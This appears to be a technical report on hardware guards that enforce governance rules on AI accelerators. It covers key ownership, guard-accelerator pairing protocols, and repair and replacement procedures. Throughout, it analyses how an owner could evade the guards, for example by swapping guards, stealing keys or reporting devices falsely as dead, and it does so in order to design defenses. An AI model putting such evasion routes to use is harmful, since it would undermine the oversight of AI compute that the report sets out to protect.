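The maker still has considerable influence because it normally signs the firmware layer that does the checking. When the chip changes hands, this layer also generates the new owner's root secret at random, on the chip, so an honest maker never learns it. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* describes how the factory can reduce this dependence by writing a buyer's public keys into the chip's permanent memory, which lets the buyer replace the maker as signer of the early firmware. But the owner's keys still derive partly from a root key that the maker provisions, according to OpenTitan, and the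 maker also supplies the read-only code.

Outsiders can at least examine OpenTitan's design. Fraunhofer AISEC's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* describes how researchers at the German institute worked with Google and lowRISC, the nonprofit that maintains OpenTitan, to test the chip. They etched and milled chip packages open, used lasers to cause circuit errors, and looked for physical signals that might reveal keys. The test tools are public, so others can repeat the work, which matters because the published summary gives no results for individual attacks. A guard may also need better cryptography than the current chip has. The chip can check its firmware with a quantum-resistant signature, but its attestation uses a conventional one. OpenTitan (2026) plans broader quantum-resistant support in the next generation.

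None of this helps a party that distrusts the owner. If the owner of guard G signs firmware that reports every training run as small, G will run it because the signature is valid. An inspector who checks a certificate from the owner's issuer learns only that the owner vouches for G. The owner could have issued that certificate for a key on an ordinary laptop.

The inspector could use the maker's certificates instead. In OpenTitan, the chip's factory identity key signs a certificate for the owner's identity key. This certificate links the owner's key to a genuine chip and gives information about the owner's firmware. But then the inspector is trusting the maker, and the owner's keys add nothing to the proof.

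A governance authority could reverse this model by becoming the guard's registered owner. OpenTitan has an option for a single permanent owner, with transfers disabled. The data-center company would then possess the guard without holding any of its keys. The authority would control the guard's firmware, but the company would lose the protection that owner-held keys were meant to provide.

### Requiring the owner's and the authority's keys

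Supporters of owner-held keys might reply that a guard should require both the owner's signature and the authority's. The owner could not remove a rule alone, and the authority could not secretly add surveillance. This works for changes that either side might abuse, but some decisions need only one signature:

| Decision | Who should sign | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Install new guard firmware | Both | The owner can refuse surveillance, and the authority can refuse to drop a rule |
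| Approve a new pairing | Both | Neither can impose a guard that the other rejects |
| Revoke a guard | Authority | An owner who had tampered with the guard would refuse to sign |
| Renew an operating license | Authority | The owner would always agree, so its signature would add nothing |
| Take a guard out of service | Owner | The accelerator stays idle until both approve a new pairing |

If an owner refused an update, the authority could still pressure it by letting the license expire. The owner could leave its machines idle rather than install firmware it distrusted, so its veto would protect its data but would not guarantee it working machines.

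Requiring two signatures would also give owners less control over when to repair flaws. A company that found a flaw in its guards would have to wait for the authority to approve the repair. Google presents ownership transfer as a way to "move away from co-signing" so that customers control their own update schedules.

Recovery is a problem too. In OpenTitan's draft, a chip can end up with no owner and no ability to accept one, and only the organization that created that version of the product can recover it. A guard with two key holders would probably need a similar recovery mechanism, and both holders would have to trust whoever controlled it.

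Two signatures are useful only if the signers have different interests. If a government owns the data center and also controls the authority's key, its rivals gain nothing from the second signature. They would want the authority's signature to require approval from several countries.

### An accelerator from one chipmaker

These measures mostly protect the external security processor. A chipmaker that controls the accelerator's firmware can still sign a version that ignores the pairing record, which would let the owner detach two rival security processors as easily as one.

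Parallel tables would still be useful because the testers could record accelerators as well as guards. If a chipmaker certified a false accelerator to respond to an inspector's queries, the false accelerator's public key would not appear in any independent table. The chipmaker would have to use the real accelerator instead, and if that accelerator's read-only code measured the firmware correctly, its attestation would reveal the changed firmware. The tables would make the bypass much harder to hide, though they would not prevent it. The chipmaker could still defeat them if it had kept a copy of the real accelerator's secret.

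Rival guards offer less for their cost because they protect each bloc from the other's backdoors but do not keep the accelerator attached. They make sense mainly inside an enclosure that physically holds the components together, or with an accelerator whose firmware needs a second signature from a party other than the chipmaker.

The second signer for firmware updates has to be someone who wants the guard to stay, such as the authority or a rival bloc. Requiring the owner's signature would let the owner reject an update that disabled the accelerator, but it would not protect the guard, because an owner who wanted to escape the guard would sign firmware that removed the pairing check.

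Outsiders would also need a way to check that the chipmaker had built this requirement into the accelerator's read-only code. Google reports that engineers are adapting OpenTitan components for the Caliptra block. Inspectors could compare the published design of such a block with images of randomly chosen accelerators. But most of the chip would be proprietary, and the chipmaker could hide a way around the block there.

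## Pairing at the factory or at installation

An accelerator and a guard may each have an identity key and a certificate from the factory, but neither has a record of which device belongs at the other end of its link. Pairing creates that record, either in a factory before either device ships or in the data center that will use them. The messages are much the same in both places, but different people have the chance to interfere.

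### From first message to encrypted link

An accelerator and its guard could authenticate each other with the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an existing standard that lets one component of a machine check another's identity and firmware. SPDM comes from the industry association DMTF, whose *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) is version 1.4. In February 2026 SPDM also became an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026), which covers mutual authentication, firmware measurement and secure sessions.

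SPDM establishes who is at the other end of a link, and other standards use the result to encrypt the link. One of them is Compute Express Link (CXL), which connects processors with accelerators and memory. Makaram and Harriman (2021), in *Compute Express Link (CXL) Link-level Integrity and Data Encryption (CXL IDE)*, describe its key setup. CXL's ordinary input and output traffic follows the encryption rules of PCIe. Adapted to accelerator A and guard G, the exchange might go as follows:

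1. A and G agree on which algorithms to use.
2. G sends its certificate chain. A checks each signature, up to an issuer's key that A already holds.
3. A sends a fresh random number, and G signs it with its identity key.
4. A sends another random number, and G returns it with signed measurements of its firmware. A compares these with its list of approved versions.
5. The two devices swap roles and repeat steps 2 to 4.
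6. Each looks for a pairing record that names the other. At a first meeting there is none, so both wait for a record signed by whoever approves pairings, check it and store it.
7. They agree on a session key.
8. G generates link keys and sends them to A inside the encrypted session.
9. Both devices load the link keys into their encryption circuits. From then on, A ignores all unprotected traffic.

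Most of these steps follow Makaram and Harriman, but the pairing record and A's refusal of unprotected traffic are additions that a guard would need.

A common method for step 7 is the Diffie–Hellman exchange. Both devices know two public numbers, say 23 and 5. A secretly picks 6 and sends 8, the remainder of 5⁶ ÷ 23. G secretly picks 15 and sends 19, the remainder of 5¹⁵ ÷ 23. A then computes the remainder of 19⁶ ÷ 23, G computes the remainder of 8¹⁵ ÷ 23, and both get 2. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, an eavesdropper who sees the two sent numbers cannot feasibly work out the shared result. A machine in the middle could still run a separate exchange with each side, so A and G must sign the numbers they send. A large quantum computer could break this method. According to PQShield's *Post-quantum security in platform management*, version 1.4 of SPDM is the first to support quantum-resistant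 methods for both authentication and key exchange.

The link keys from step 8 encrypt the bulk traffic. Each direction has its own 256-bit key, and the sender's copy must match the receiver's. The sender attaches 96-bit tags that reveal any alteration. The devices can keep the session open and use it to replace the link keys later without losing data.

The guard or the accelerator must generate the link keys. In an ordinary server, the host processor or a management controller usually sends the requests and the accelerator responds, according to the vendor guide *What Is SPDM and Why Is It Showing Up in Hardware Security*. Makaram and Harriman write that everyone has to trust whatever sets up the encryption. But the host of a guarded accelerator belongs to the owner. If it generated the keys, the owner could load them into an ordinary card and discard the guard.

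CXL's input and output traffic can stay encrypted through a switch, but the switch has to decrypt memory and cache traffic and encrypt it again, so whoever controls the switch could send that traffic around the guard. Designers can also choose whether the receiver must check the tags on memory and cache traffic before using the data. In the stricter mode, the receiver holds each group of five data units until it has checked their tag. In the faster mode, one tag covers 128 units, and the receiver can use them before checking it. A guarded accelerator would probably need the stricter mode, because in the faster mode it might start to carry out a forged command before detecting the forgery.

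If a tag is wrong, the receiver drops all further protected traffic until someone resets the link, and the reset erases the keys. So anyone who replaces G with another card has to repeat the whole exchange. But anyone who can disturb the link can stop the accelerator, which CXL's encryption is not designed to prevent.

### One accelerator and two guards

Suppose the owner of accelerator A has two certified guards, G and H, and the pairing record names A and G.

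If G checks A but A does not check G, the owner can replace G with an ordinary network card, and A works as before. Servers normally use SPDM with this one-way check, so copying current practice would let the accelerator run without G.

If A checks its guard but the guards don't check their accelerators, the owner can move A to a room that no inspector visits and connect it to H. The owner then connects G to a cheap computer that imitates a nearly idle accelerator. G signs reports that its accelerator has been almost idle, which match what G observed. If G had required A's signature on a fresh random number, the imitation would have failed.

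Even if both sides check certificates, A can still work with H, because H is genuine. Whether A should accept H depends on how strict the pairing record is.

### Any certified guard, a listed group or one named guard

The loosest rule lets A work with any certified guard. This makes repairs easy, since any certified spare can replace a broken guard. But suppose each guard stops its accelerator after 100 units of training a month. The owner could run A for 100 units with G, then move it to another guard, H, and run it for 100 more. To prevent this, H would have to obtain G's count before starting.

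A stricter record lists a group of guards that the accelerator will accept. For example, a rack might contain 72 accelerators and 76 guards, including four spares, and each accelerator would accept any of the 76. By rotating the spares, the owner could gain at most four extra allowances on top of the 72, or about 6%. If the record names only G, the owner gains no extra allowances, but A stays idle whenever G is broken.

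The rules differ even more when someone steals a guard's private key, because a thief can copy one key into any number of false guards. Under the loosest rule, one key would free every accelerator in the fleet, at least until someone noticed the duplicates and revoked the key. In a fleet of 100,000 accelerators, the thief would need about 1,400 keys under the group rule, one for each group, and 100,000 keys if every record named a single guard. If a laboratory could extract one key a week, the work would take one week under the loosest rule, 27 years under the group rule and about 1,900 years with single-guard records.

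| Pairing rule | When a guard fails | Gain from swapping guards | Stolen keys needed to free 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any certified guard | Install any spare | One extra allowance per spare | 1 |
| Group of 72 accelerators and 76 guards | Use one of four spares | About 6% | About 1,400 |
| One named guard | Obtain a new pairing record | None | 100,000 |

Giving each guard its own key therefore offers much less protection if every accelerator accepts every guard. The group rule seems reasonable for most data centers because it keeps most of the security and lets technicians replace a guard without asking anyone.

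The record could contain fingerprints of the devices' public keys, a serial number and the approver's signature. None of this is secret, so A can keep the record in ordinary memory and check the signature at every start. But an owner might restore an old record that names a guard whose key has since leaked. To reject such a record, A needs a small amount of protected storage for the highest serial number it has accepted. Fuses could hold a guard's 32-byte fingerprint instead, but each new pairing would use up another 256 fuses.

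### Certificates or a shared secret

Two devices could also authenticate each other without certificates. The factory would write the same random 256-bit number, K, into both A and G. At each start, A sends a random number r and G sends a random number s. G replies with a hash of K, r, s and its own name, and A replies with a hash of K, r, s and A's name. Only a device that holds K can compute these hashes. Including the names prevents an attacker from sending A's answer back to it. Both devices can then derive a session key from K, r and s.

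This takes less circuitry than public-key cryptography and should withstand quantum computers. It also ties two particular devices together without a separate record. An issuer who later became dishonest could not make a fake guard for A, because a new certificate would not contain K.

But K exists in two places, or three if the factory kept a copy. An attacker can extract it from whichever chip is weaker. An inspector learns little from the hashes, since A could have computed G's answer itself. K only identifies G, so A would still need a signed measurement to learn what firmware G runs.

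The two methods work better together. A and G could use certificates at their first meeting and agree on K inside the encrypted session, so nobody at the factory would need to see K. They would then require K at every later start. Someone who stole the issuer's key after pairing could certify a false guard, but A would reject that guard unless the thief could also get a new pairing approved.

### The flexHEG protocol for clusters

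The key exchange that Petrie and Aarne describe for guards in a cluster has seven steps:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which, with a unique ID for each device.
2. Each guard reads this map and lists the devices to which it must send data.
3. It obtains their public keys from a local table or from an external governance system, which also returns an approval certificate and may set bandwidth or time limits.
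4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts its outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each approved recipient's public key and sends it to them.
6. Each recipient decrypts the session keys it receives. It can also check that it has approval to communicate with the senders.
7. It loads the approved keys into the circuit that decrypts its incoming data.

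Each sender uses one key for all its recipients, so 1,000 guards that all exchanged data with one another would need 1,000 session keys, compared with 499,500 if every pair had a separate key. The guards would still have to perform 999,000 public-key encryptions to distribute their keys. Petrie and Aarne expect that a central approval service could reduce this work.

To limit forgery by a compromised recipient, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each guard occasionally use its private key to sign a running hash of what it has sent.

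As listed, step 5 of the protocol doesn't authenticate the sender of the session key. Encryption hides the key from outsiders, but anyone who knew a guard's public key could encrypt a session key and claim that it came from another guard. The steps also include no fresh challenge and no check of the other guard's firmware. SPDM's signed messages could supply all three.

The protocol sets up keys only between guards and relies largely on the enclosure to protect the wires between each guard and its own accelerator. Petrie and Aarne say that if the enclosure covers only one chip, the data leaving that chip should ideally be encrypted, but they do not explain how the accelerator would recognize a guard. If an owner opened the enclosure without setting off an alarm and attached a different accelerator, the other guards would not detect the change, because they check only the guard's key.

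Some network switches do arithmetic on the data they carry, such as adding up results from many accelerators. These switches have to decrypt the data first, so Petrie and Aarne would make them flexHEG nodes too. A data center would then have to certify and list its switches along with its accelerators' guards.

### Graphcore, HETEE and T-Edge

Researchers have built three systems that join an accelerator to a separate security controller to protect a customer's data. None of them encrypts the connection between the two.

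*Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos et al., 2023) describes security features added to the GC200, an AI chip from the British company Graphcore. A separate microcontroller on the circuit board is the root of trust. It generates its own secret when it first starts, and the board's identity key is derived from that secret. When a customer's task begins, the microcontroller locks the host out of the accelerator's memory and loads encryption keys into the accelerator. Circuits on the accelerator then encrypt its PCIe traffic at full speed, 32 gigabytes per second in each direction. The added circuits take up less than 1% of the chip.

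For production, the team proposed a defense against someone who swaps the microcontroller for a malicious one during assembly:

1. The manufacturer creates a secret for each batch of microcontrollers and includes it in their encrypted firmware.
2. After assembly, a tester resets the board and sends a fresh random number.
3. The microcontroller returns its certificate requests and a statement that contains the number. It signs the statement with a key derived from the batch secret.
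4. The manufacturer checks the signature and the number, then issues the certificates.

A microcontroller without the batch secret fails this test. The certificate for the batch's signing key expires on the production date, so a secret that leaked later would be of little use. But someone who extracted the secret from one microcontroller during production could pass off other microcontrollers as part of the batch. The test also covers only the microcontroller. The team describes no identity key in the accelerator, so a board might keep its identity if someone replaced the accelerator.

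On the finished board, only wires and a shared reset signal connect the microcontroller to the accelerator. The microcontroller sends the encryption keys over those wires unprotected, and Vaswani and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with physical access could read them. For later versions, they propose moving the root of trust onto the accelerator chip. That would remove the exposed wires, but also the separate chip that another company could make or inspect.

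In a test on one accelerator running at reduced speed, the largest model took 1,123 seconds to train instead of 1,089, or 3% longer, while the smallest took 58% longer. Setup and shutdown accounted for 96% of the extra time, and encryption during training for the other 4%. A pairing exchange at startup should therefore add very little time to a training run that lasts weeks.

*Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2019) describes HETEE, a design that works with unmodified accelerators. Its controller, a small computer outside the accelerators, manages the PCIe switches between a server and its GPUs. The server can see only the GPUs that the controller assigns to it. When the controller takes a GPU back for confidential work, it first wipes or resets the GPU. A tamper-resistant box would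 hold the controller, the switches and the GPUs, because data moves between them unencrypted.

Of the three, HETEE is the closest to an external guard, and it needs no help from the chipmaker. Its controller can cut off a GPU by changing a route in the switch. But a GPU outside the box works normally, so the protection depends entirely on the box. The controller's attestation covers its own firmware and system software but does not identify the GPUs. *T-Edge* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also argues that a dishonest cloud provider could use a maintenance opening in HETEE's case without setting off the protection.

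Zhu and colleagues tested a partial version with four Nvidia GPUs. It completed 12.34% less work per second than an unprotected server when running trained models and 9.87% less when training them. The delay for a single answer rose by 121.4% on average. Part of that delay arose because the prototype's controller could not run Nvidia's software, so the untrusted host ran it instead. The results therefore measure speed and do not show that the protection works. The team put the cost of a controller and switches for eight GPUs, excluding the box, at $2,779, about 4% of the price of eight of Nvidia's V100 GPUs at the time.

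T-Edge avoids the exposed link by using a chip that already contains both an Arm processor and a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which users can reconfigure to speed up particular tasks. The processor's secure mode controls access to the FPGA. At startup, trusted firmware measures the software and the FPGA's configuration, then signs the result with the device's key. The processor and FPGA need no pairing exchange because nobody can separate them without breaking into the chip. In a test on a development board, the checks added 41.65 milliseconds to a startup time of about 2.1 seconds and caused no measurable slowdown afterward.

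T-Edge's method of assigning keys may be more useful for guards than its hardware. After manufacture, each device goes to a separate provisioning service, which has the device generate its private key and publishes a table of serial numbers and public keys. The service also signs the startup firmware. Shen and colleagues separate the service from the manufacturer so that users who only partly trust the manufacturer can choose their own service. Several governments could use a similar step to check accelerators and guards before the devices reach their owners.

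| System | What ties the parts together | Main weakness for use as a guard | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphcore | Wires on one circuit board | Attackers can read keys on the wires | 3% to 58% more training time |
| HETEE | Switches inside a tamper-resistant box | A GPU outside the box is free | 9.87% to 12.34% less throughput |
| T-Edge | One chip | No other company can supply the controller separately | 41.65 milliseconds at startup |

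None of the three makes an accelerator depend on its controller. Graphcore's chip can run unprotected work, HETEE returns its GPUs to the server when no confidential tasks need them, and T-Edge runs whatever the owner loads and reports what was loaded. The keyed link that would keep a detached accelerator idle is untested in all three.

### Pairing in the factory

In factory pairing, workers connect A and G at the plant that assembles the server, and the two devices run the exchange and store the record before they are shipped together. The plant can use an isolated network, and inspectors from several countries can watch one site more easily than hundreds of data centers. If A already will not run without G, a smuggler who steals A on its way to the customer has to steal G as well, and the rules still apply to the stolen accelerator.

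Factory pairing protects against substitution of a guard, but not against physical tampering in transit. If a thief has extracted the key of another certified guard, H, and puts H in the box instead of G, A rejects H because it doesn't match the pairing record. But if someone alters G without damaging its keys and puts it back, A will accept it. The enclosure must prevent this tampering.

The main drawback of factory pairing is that the buyer has to choose a guard before the accelerator ships. If the guard breaks in transit, its accelerator sits idle. Large cloud companies also have their own network hardware and ways of setting up clusters, which Petrie and Aarne say would be costly to replace. Factory pairing can't be applied to accelerators already in use, and a corrupt factory could mispair whole shipments.

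However, locking and pairing can happen at different times. The factory could store the issuer's public key in A and set A to stay idle until it receives a signed pairing record. A diverted accelerator would then be useless without a guard, but the customer could still choose the guard later. This seems better than full factory pairing for most new accelerators, although it requires the same changes to the accelerator's firmware.

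### Pairing at installation

Pairing at installation suits retrofits, which Petrie and Aarne think may be especially important in countries that cannot buy Nvidia's newest chips. They also want flexHEG to be available at short notice to governments that have not had years to prepare for a treaty. But pairing at installation takes place in a building that the owner controls.

In the simplest version, A accepts the first certified guard it is connected to and rejects all others. This needs no outside help, but the owner chooses the guard and could choose one whose key a laboratory has already extracted, so someone else has to approve the choice, online or in person.

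With online approval, A and G each sign a statement that names the other, and the owner forwards both statements to an approval server. The server checks that the certificates are valid and that neither device is already paired, then signs the pairing record. To catch a guard substituted in transit, the server also needs the guard maker's list of which guards went to which customer. An attacker who replaced G with H would then have to alter the list too.

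The server can check keys and signatures but not cables, so it could approve a correct pairing for an accelerator whose fastest links run to unguarded neighbors. A trusted installer can inspect the wiring and the enclosure's seals, but at ten minutes per accelerator, 100,000 accelerators would take one person about 16,700 hours, or eight years of full-time work. The owner might also bribe the installer. A practical compromise is to approve every pairing online and have inspectors from two rival parties visit a random sample of racks.

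A retrofitted accelerator may have spent years in its owner's hands, and the owner could have tampered with it before it received the firmware that checks for a guard. The installer would have to rely on the accelerator's own attestation to detect any tampering.

### What each view of the root favors

A chipmaker that holds the root would probably prefer to pair at the factory. It already puts keys into accelerators there and could sell a server with the guards in place. It would need no staff in customers' buildings, and customers would not have to wait for an approval server. But customers would have to accept whichever guards the chipmaker had certified by the time of pairing.

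A governance authority has more reason to prefer pairing at installation, since a treaty would have to cover accelerators that owners bought before it existed. Approving each pairing would also give the authority an up-to-date registry of who has which devices. The authority would still want new accelerators to leave the factory locked until paired, because owners could otherwise use them without its approval.

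Those who want no single key holder need a factory step for a different reason. Each government's testers have to record the guards' public keys before the owners receive the guards. The pairing can come later if each guard carries the governments' signed statements. Two guards built by rival blocs would come from different factories, so they could be paired with the accelerator only at final assembly or in the data center.

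An owner who wants to hold the keys would add its own keys to the guard, then pair the guard with the accelerator at installation. This is the riskiest arrangement for everyone else, because the owner, whom the guard is supposed to restrain, would also decide which guard the accelerator accepts.

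## Repairs, replacements and resale

A pairing record names two devices. When one of them breaks, moves or changes owner, the owner needs a new record, and whoever approves it has to decide whether the old device is out of use. The flexHEG papers deal mainly with that last question. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction and having inspectors check at random that registered owners still have the others. No published design explains how to pair the remaining device again, so the procedures that follow are inferences.

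### Six ways a pair can change

Suppose accelerator A fails while its guard, G, still works, and the owner wants to install accelerator B instead. The replacement might go as follows:

1. Prove the old state. G signs a report containing its pairing record, its usage count and the time when A stopped responding.
2. Revoke. The approver declares A's certificate and the A–G record invalid.
3. Erase. G deletes its session keys and any secret it shared with A. If A still responds at all, it erases its own keys too.
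4. Approve. The approver checks that B is genuine, belongs to the same owner and has no other guard. It then signs a B–G record with a higher serial number.
5. Pair again. B and G authenticate each other, as in a first pairing, and store the record.
6. Record. The registry links B to G and lists A as awaiting disposal.

G must keep its usage count throughout. Otherwise, an owner could get a fresh training allowance by replacing an accelerator.

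If the guard fails instead, A signs the report, the approver revokes G, and A erases the secrets it shared with G. A new guard, H, receives the approved record and pairs with A. This case is riskier because a working accelerator will accept a new guard. A has no record of what G had counted, so the approver would have to use G's last report or treat the current allowance as spent. The new record's higher serial number makes A reject G if G turns out to still work. The registry lists G as awaiting disposal.

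Technicians often replace a whole board or tray to get a server running, then repair the old one elsewhere. If each accelerator shares a tray with its guard, the pairs stay together. The outgoing guards sign their state and erase the owner's data, and the incoming guards prove that they already have approved partners. The approver cancels the old tray's permission to run at that site and approves the new tray. The registry records where each tray is. If the guards are on a separate board, replacing that board breaks every pair. Eight accelerators would need eight new records, although the approver could sign them together.

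Before the owner returns an accelerator to its maker, the accelerator and its guard both sign a final report and erase the owner's data, but keep their identity keys so the maker can recognize them. The approver suspends the pairing and signs a temporary record that lets the accelerator work only with the maker's test guard. If the same accelerator comes back, the approver revokes the temporary record and signs a new record for the original pair. If the maker sends a different accelerator, the owner follows the procedure for a failed accelerator. A repair center full of accelerators without their usual guards would attract thieves, so the registry should show who has the device at each stage.

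A resale is simplest if the pair stays together. The seller has both devices attest that they work and signs a release. The approver checks the buyer and revokes the seller's rights, and the devices erase the seller's data and keys. The approver then signs a record naming the same two devices and the new owner, the devices repeat their pairing exchange, and the registry updates the owner. If the seller keeps the guard, the accelerator stays locked until the buyer gets an approved replacement.

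Scrapped devices need no new pairing. The devices sign a last report, the approver permanently revokes both certificates, and the chips erase their secrets, for example by entering Caliptra's scrap state. A trusted facility then destroys the chips and signs a statement listing their serial numbers. The registry should keep the closed entries so that nobody can register the same identities again.

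### When the old device cannot sign

If chip A dies, it can't sign its own release. Its partner, G, can provide some evidence by reporting when A stopped responding, but the report would be the same if the owner had unplugged A.

The approver therefore needs physical evidence. It could revoke A's certificate at once and approve B for 30 days, then make the approval permanent when a trusted facility confirms that A has arrived. If A no longer responds, the facility would have to identify it by its markings and seals, which the owner could have forged. Cameras might show whether the chip at the facility is the one removed from the rack. *International Security Applications* suggests that trusted parties install tamper-resistant cameras in data centers. It also suggests that guards log when they lose power and that owners explain these gaps to inspectors; a repair would explain one such gap.

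Falsely reporting an accelerator as dead gains the owner little on its own, because the hidden accelerator still works only with the guard it was paired with. Falsely reporting a guard as dead is more useful, because it gives a laboratory a real guard to take apart without having to explain the damage. The owner could also report a working pair as dead and move it to a secret site, where the guard would keep enforcing its old rules but no inspector would see it. If the pair needs operating licenses, it will stop working when the last one expires.

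### How many approvals a large fleet needs

Nobody has failure data for guarded accelerators, so an estimate has to start from ordinary training runs. The best-known figures, now dated, come from Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes 58.7% of them to GPU problems. At that rate, 100,000 accelerators would have about 10,100 GPU problems a year, or 28 a day.

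Newer figures from Meta are lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would have about 29 interruptions a day from all causes if each server holds eight GPUs. GPU memory, computing circuits and other GPU parts accounted for about 32% of interruptions. Another 18% came from PCIe devices, which include both GPUs and storage drives.

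Many of these problems don't require a new part. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites two studies of how often restarting the software on the same hardware was enough. Restarting resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese internet company, but 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. A restart leaves the pair intact, and the devices only need a new session key. Some of the remaining 27% to 77% of failures need only a hardware reset, so the assumption that half of GPU failures lead to a replacement is rough and may be too high.

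Network cards are the closest comparison for estimating how often guards fail. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a report from Alibaba that 0.057% of the links between network cards and their switches fail each month. If each accelerator has one guard, and every failed link requires a new one, about 680 guards would need replacing each year per 100,000 accelerators. The actual number could be lower, because many failed links probably need only a new cable, or higher, because a guard with tamper sensors might fail more often than an ordinary card.

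| For 100,000 accelerators | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions a day | 29 | 29 | 80 |
| Share caused by accelerators | 32% | 40% | 50% |
| Share of those that need a replacement | 27% | 50% | 77% |
| Accelerators replaced a year | 900 | 2,100 | 11,200 |
| Guards replaced a year | 680 | 680 | 680 |
| Re-pairings a year | 1,600 | 2,800 | 11,900 |
| Approvals a day | 4 | 8 | 33 |

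The high case uses another figure from Salpekar and colleagues, a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. That is nearly three times the failure rate per GPU in the smaller job. IBM's failure rates are also above the middle case. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If those rates count servers, 12,500 servers would have 3,000 to 7,500 failures a year.

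The labels in failure records add to the uncertainty. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists about 55,000 incidents over three months. Only 264 are labelled "GPU Memory Error" or "GPU Unavailable", while almost 20,000 are labelled "CUDA Error", which can come from either hardware or software. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a cluster with 504 GPUs, warns that operators remove machines for poor performance or as a precaution, as well as for confirmed defects. A removed machine needs no new pairing if its parts stay together.

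A small office could handle eight approvals a day, which would take 80 minutes at ten minutes each. A surge would be harder to handle. If a defect forced an owner to replace 5,000 guards in a month, the office would get about 167 requests a day, just when it had the most reason to check them carefully.

### Waiting for approval or keeping spares

With eight re-pairings a day and a one-day wait for each, an average of eight accelerators would be idle, less than 0.01% of the fleet. But most large training runs need all their accelerators at once, so one missing accelerator can stop the others.

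Salpekar and colleagues found that a conventional run on 100,000 GPUs would spend 10 of the 18 minutes between failures recovering. If each recovery also required an eight-minute wait for approval, the run would make no progress. Their own method stops only the group of GPUs that contains the failed one and reduces the pause to three minutes. A one-day wait for approval would still leave the run without that group all day.

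Operators already keep spare servers to avoid waiting for repairs. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that the language model's developers kept four backup servers for the 60 in use. ByteDance's standby machines test themselves before they join a job. A guarded data center could add pairing to those tests. Each spare server would hold accelerators and guards that were already approved, so it could take over while the approver dealt with the broken server.

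These spares follow the pairing rule because every accelerator keeps its one named guard. Stocking spare guards on their own would be cheaper, but it would require the less secure rule that lets an accelerator work with any guard in a group.

Suppose each failure takes one server out of use until its new pairing is approved. If failures are independent, 18 spare servers would be enough 99.9% of the time with a one-day wait for approval, and about 80 with a one-week wait. Those 80 servers would hold 640 accelerators, or 0.64% of the fleet, and would cost about $19 million at an assumed $30,000 per accelerator. At the same price, the whole fleet would cost $3 billion, or about $2 million a day over a four-year life, so the spares would pay for themselves if they prevented ten days of complete stoppage in that time.

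The extra spares are also few compared with those operators may need anyway. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), a study of 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois, projects that larger systems would need a surplus of 5% to 20% to cover failures. In one incident, a server was out of use for 23 hours although it needed only a restart. A one-day approval could often happen during such delays. A large company with spare servers can therefore tolerate the wait, but a university with four servers and no spare could lose a quarter of its capacity for a week.

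### Sealed enclosures and maintenance

A secure enclosure makes repairs much harder. Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody open it once it is closed, but an enclosure with more accelerators is more likely to contain one that needs attention. If 2.1% of accelerators need replacing each year, as in the middle case above, a sealed rack of 72 would have about a 78% chance of at least one such failure in its first year and would lose about six accelerators in four years.

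Petrie and Aarne propose putting surplus accelerators in the enclosure, much as solid-state drives contain spare memory. At the same failure rate, a rack of 84 would have about a 98% chance of still having 72 working accelerators after four years. The surplus is 17%, close to the 20% extra cost that they think would be a significant burden even with high-level support. However, the owner could use all 84 at first, so the surplus would not be entirely wasted.

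The network layout also affects how easily software can work around a failed accelerator. In Nvidia's NVL72, accelerators connect through central switches, so avoiding a failed one is fairly easy. Google connects its own AI accelerators, called TPUs, in a grid where traffic passes through neighboring chips, so one failure complicates the routing.

Surplus accelerators can't replace other parts that fail. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, storage drives caused 4.4% of interruptions, and network switches and cables caused 5.3%. Designers would have to duplicate such parts or put them where technicians could reach them without breaking a seal.

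An enclosure around each accelerator and its guard avoids most of this. The owner wouldn't need a separate surplus in every rack. But a fault in either chip would mean replacing both, so in the middle case the owner would replace about 11% of the units in four years. Petrie and Aarne also expect small enclosures to take longer to design because they have to fit each type of accelerator closely. One security advantage of small enclosures is that breaking one open frees only one accelerator.

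Technicians would need to open a repairable enclosure under supervision. Inspectors could watch them open it, let the tamper circuit wipe the keys, and check the work. An issuer would then certify new identities, and the devices would pair again. This works only if the tamper circuit erases the keys without destroying the accelerator.

### Intel's registration of multi-processor servers

Intel already runs a service that approves changes to a group of chips. In a server with several processors, SGX needs all of them to share a set of platform keys. Intel's *SGX Multi-Package Attestation Components* describes what happens when someone adds or replaces a processor:

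1. The server's startup firmware finds that one processor has no matching stored keys. It turns SGX off and creates a request that identifies the new processor.
2. Software on the server sends the request to Intel's registration service.
3. The service checks that the processor has a valid certificate and is compatible with the others. It then signs a membership certificate.
4. The server restarts. The existing processors verify the membership certificate and a signature from the new processor, then share the platform keys with it.
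5. The new processor encrypts the shared keys with its own hardware key, and the startup firmware stores the result for later starts.

The request is unsigned because the startup firmware can't use the processor's private key. This is safe because the existing processors check the new processor's signature before they share anything. An accelerator and a replacement guard could follow nearly the same steps.

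While the server waits, it can do work that doesn't need SGX, but a guarded accelerator could do no work at all. Intel also warns that the procedure may not suit sites without internet access unless they can get the answer promptly or install the membership certificate later. Those sites are often the most secretive, and they might matter most to a treaty.

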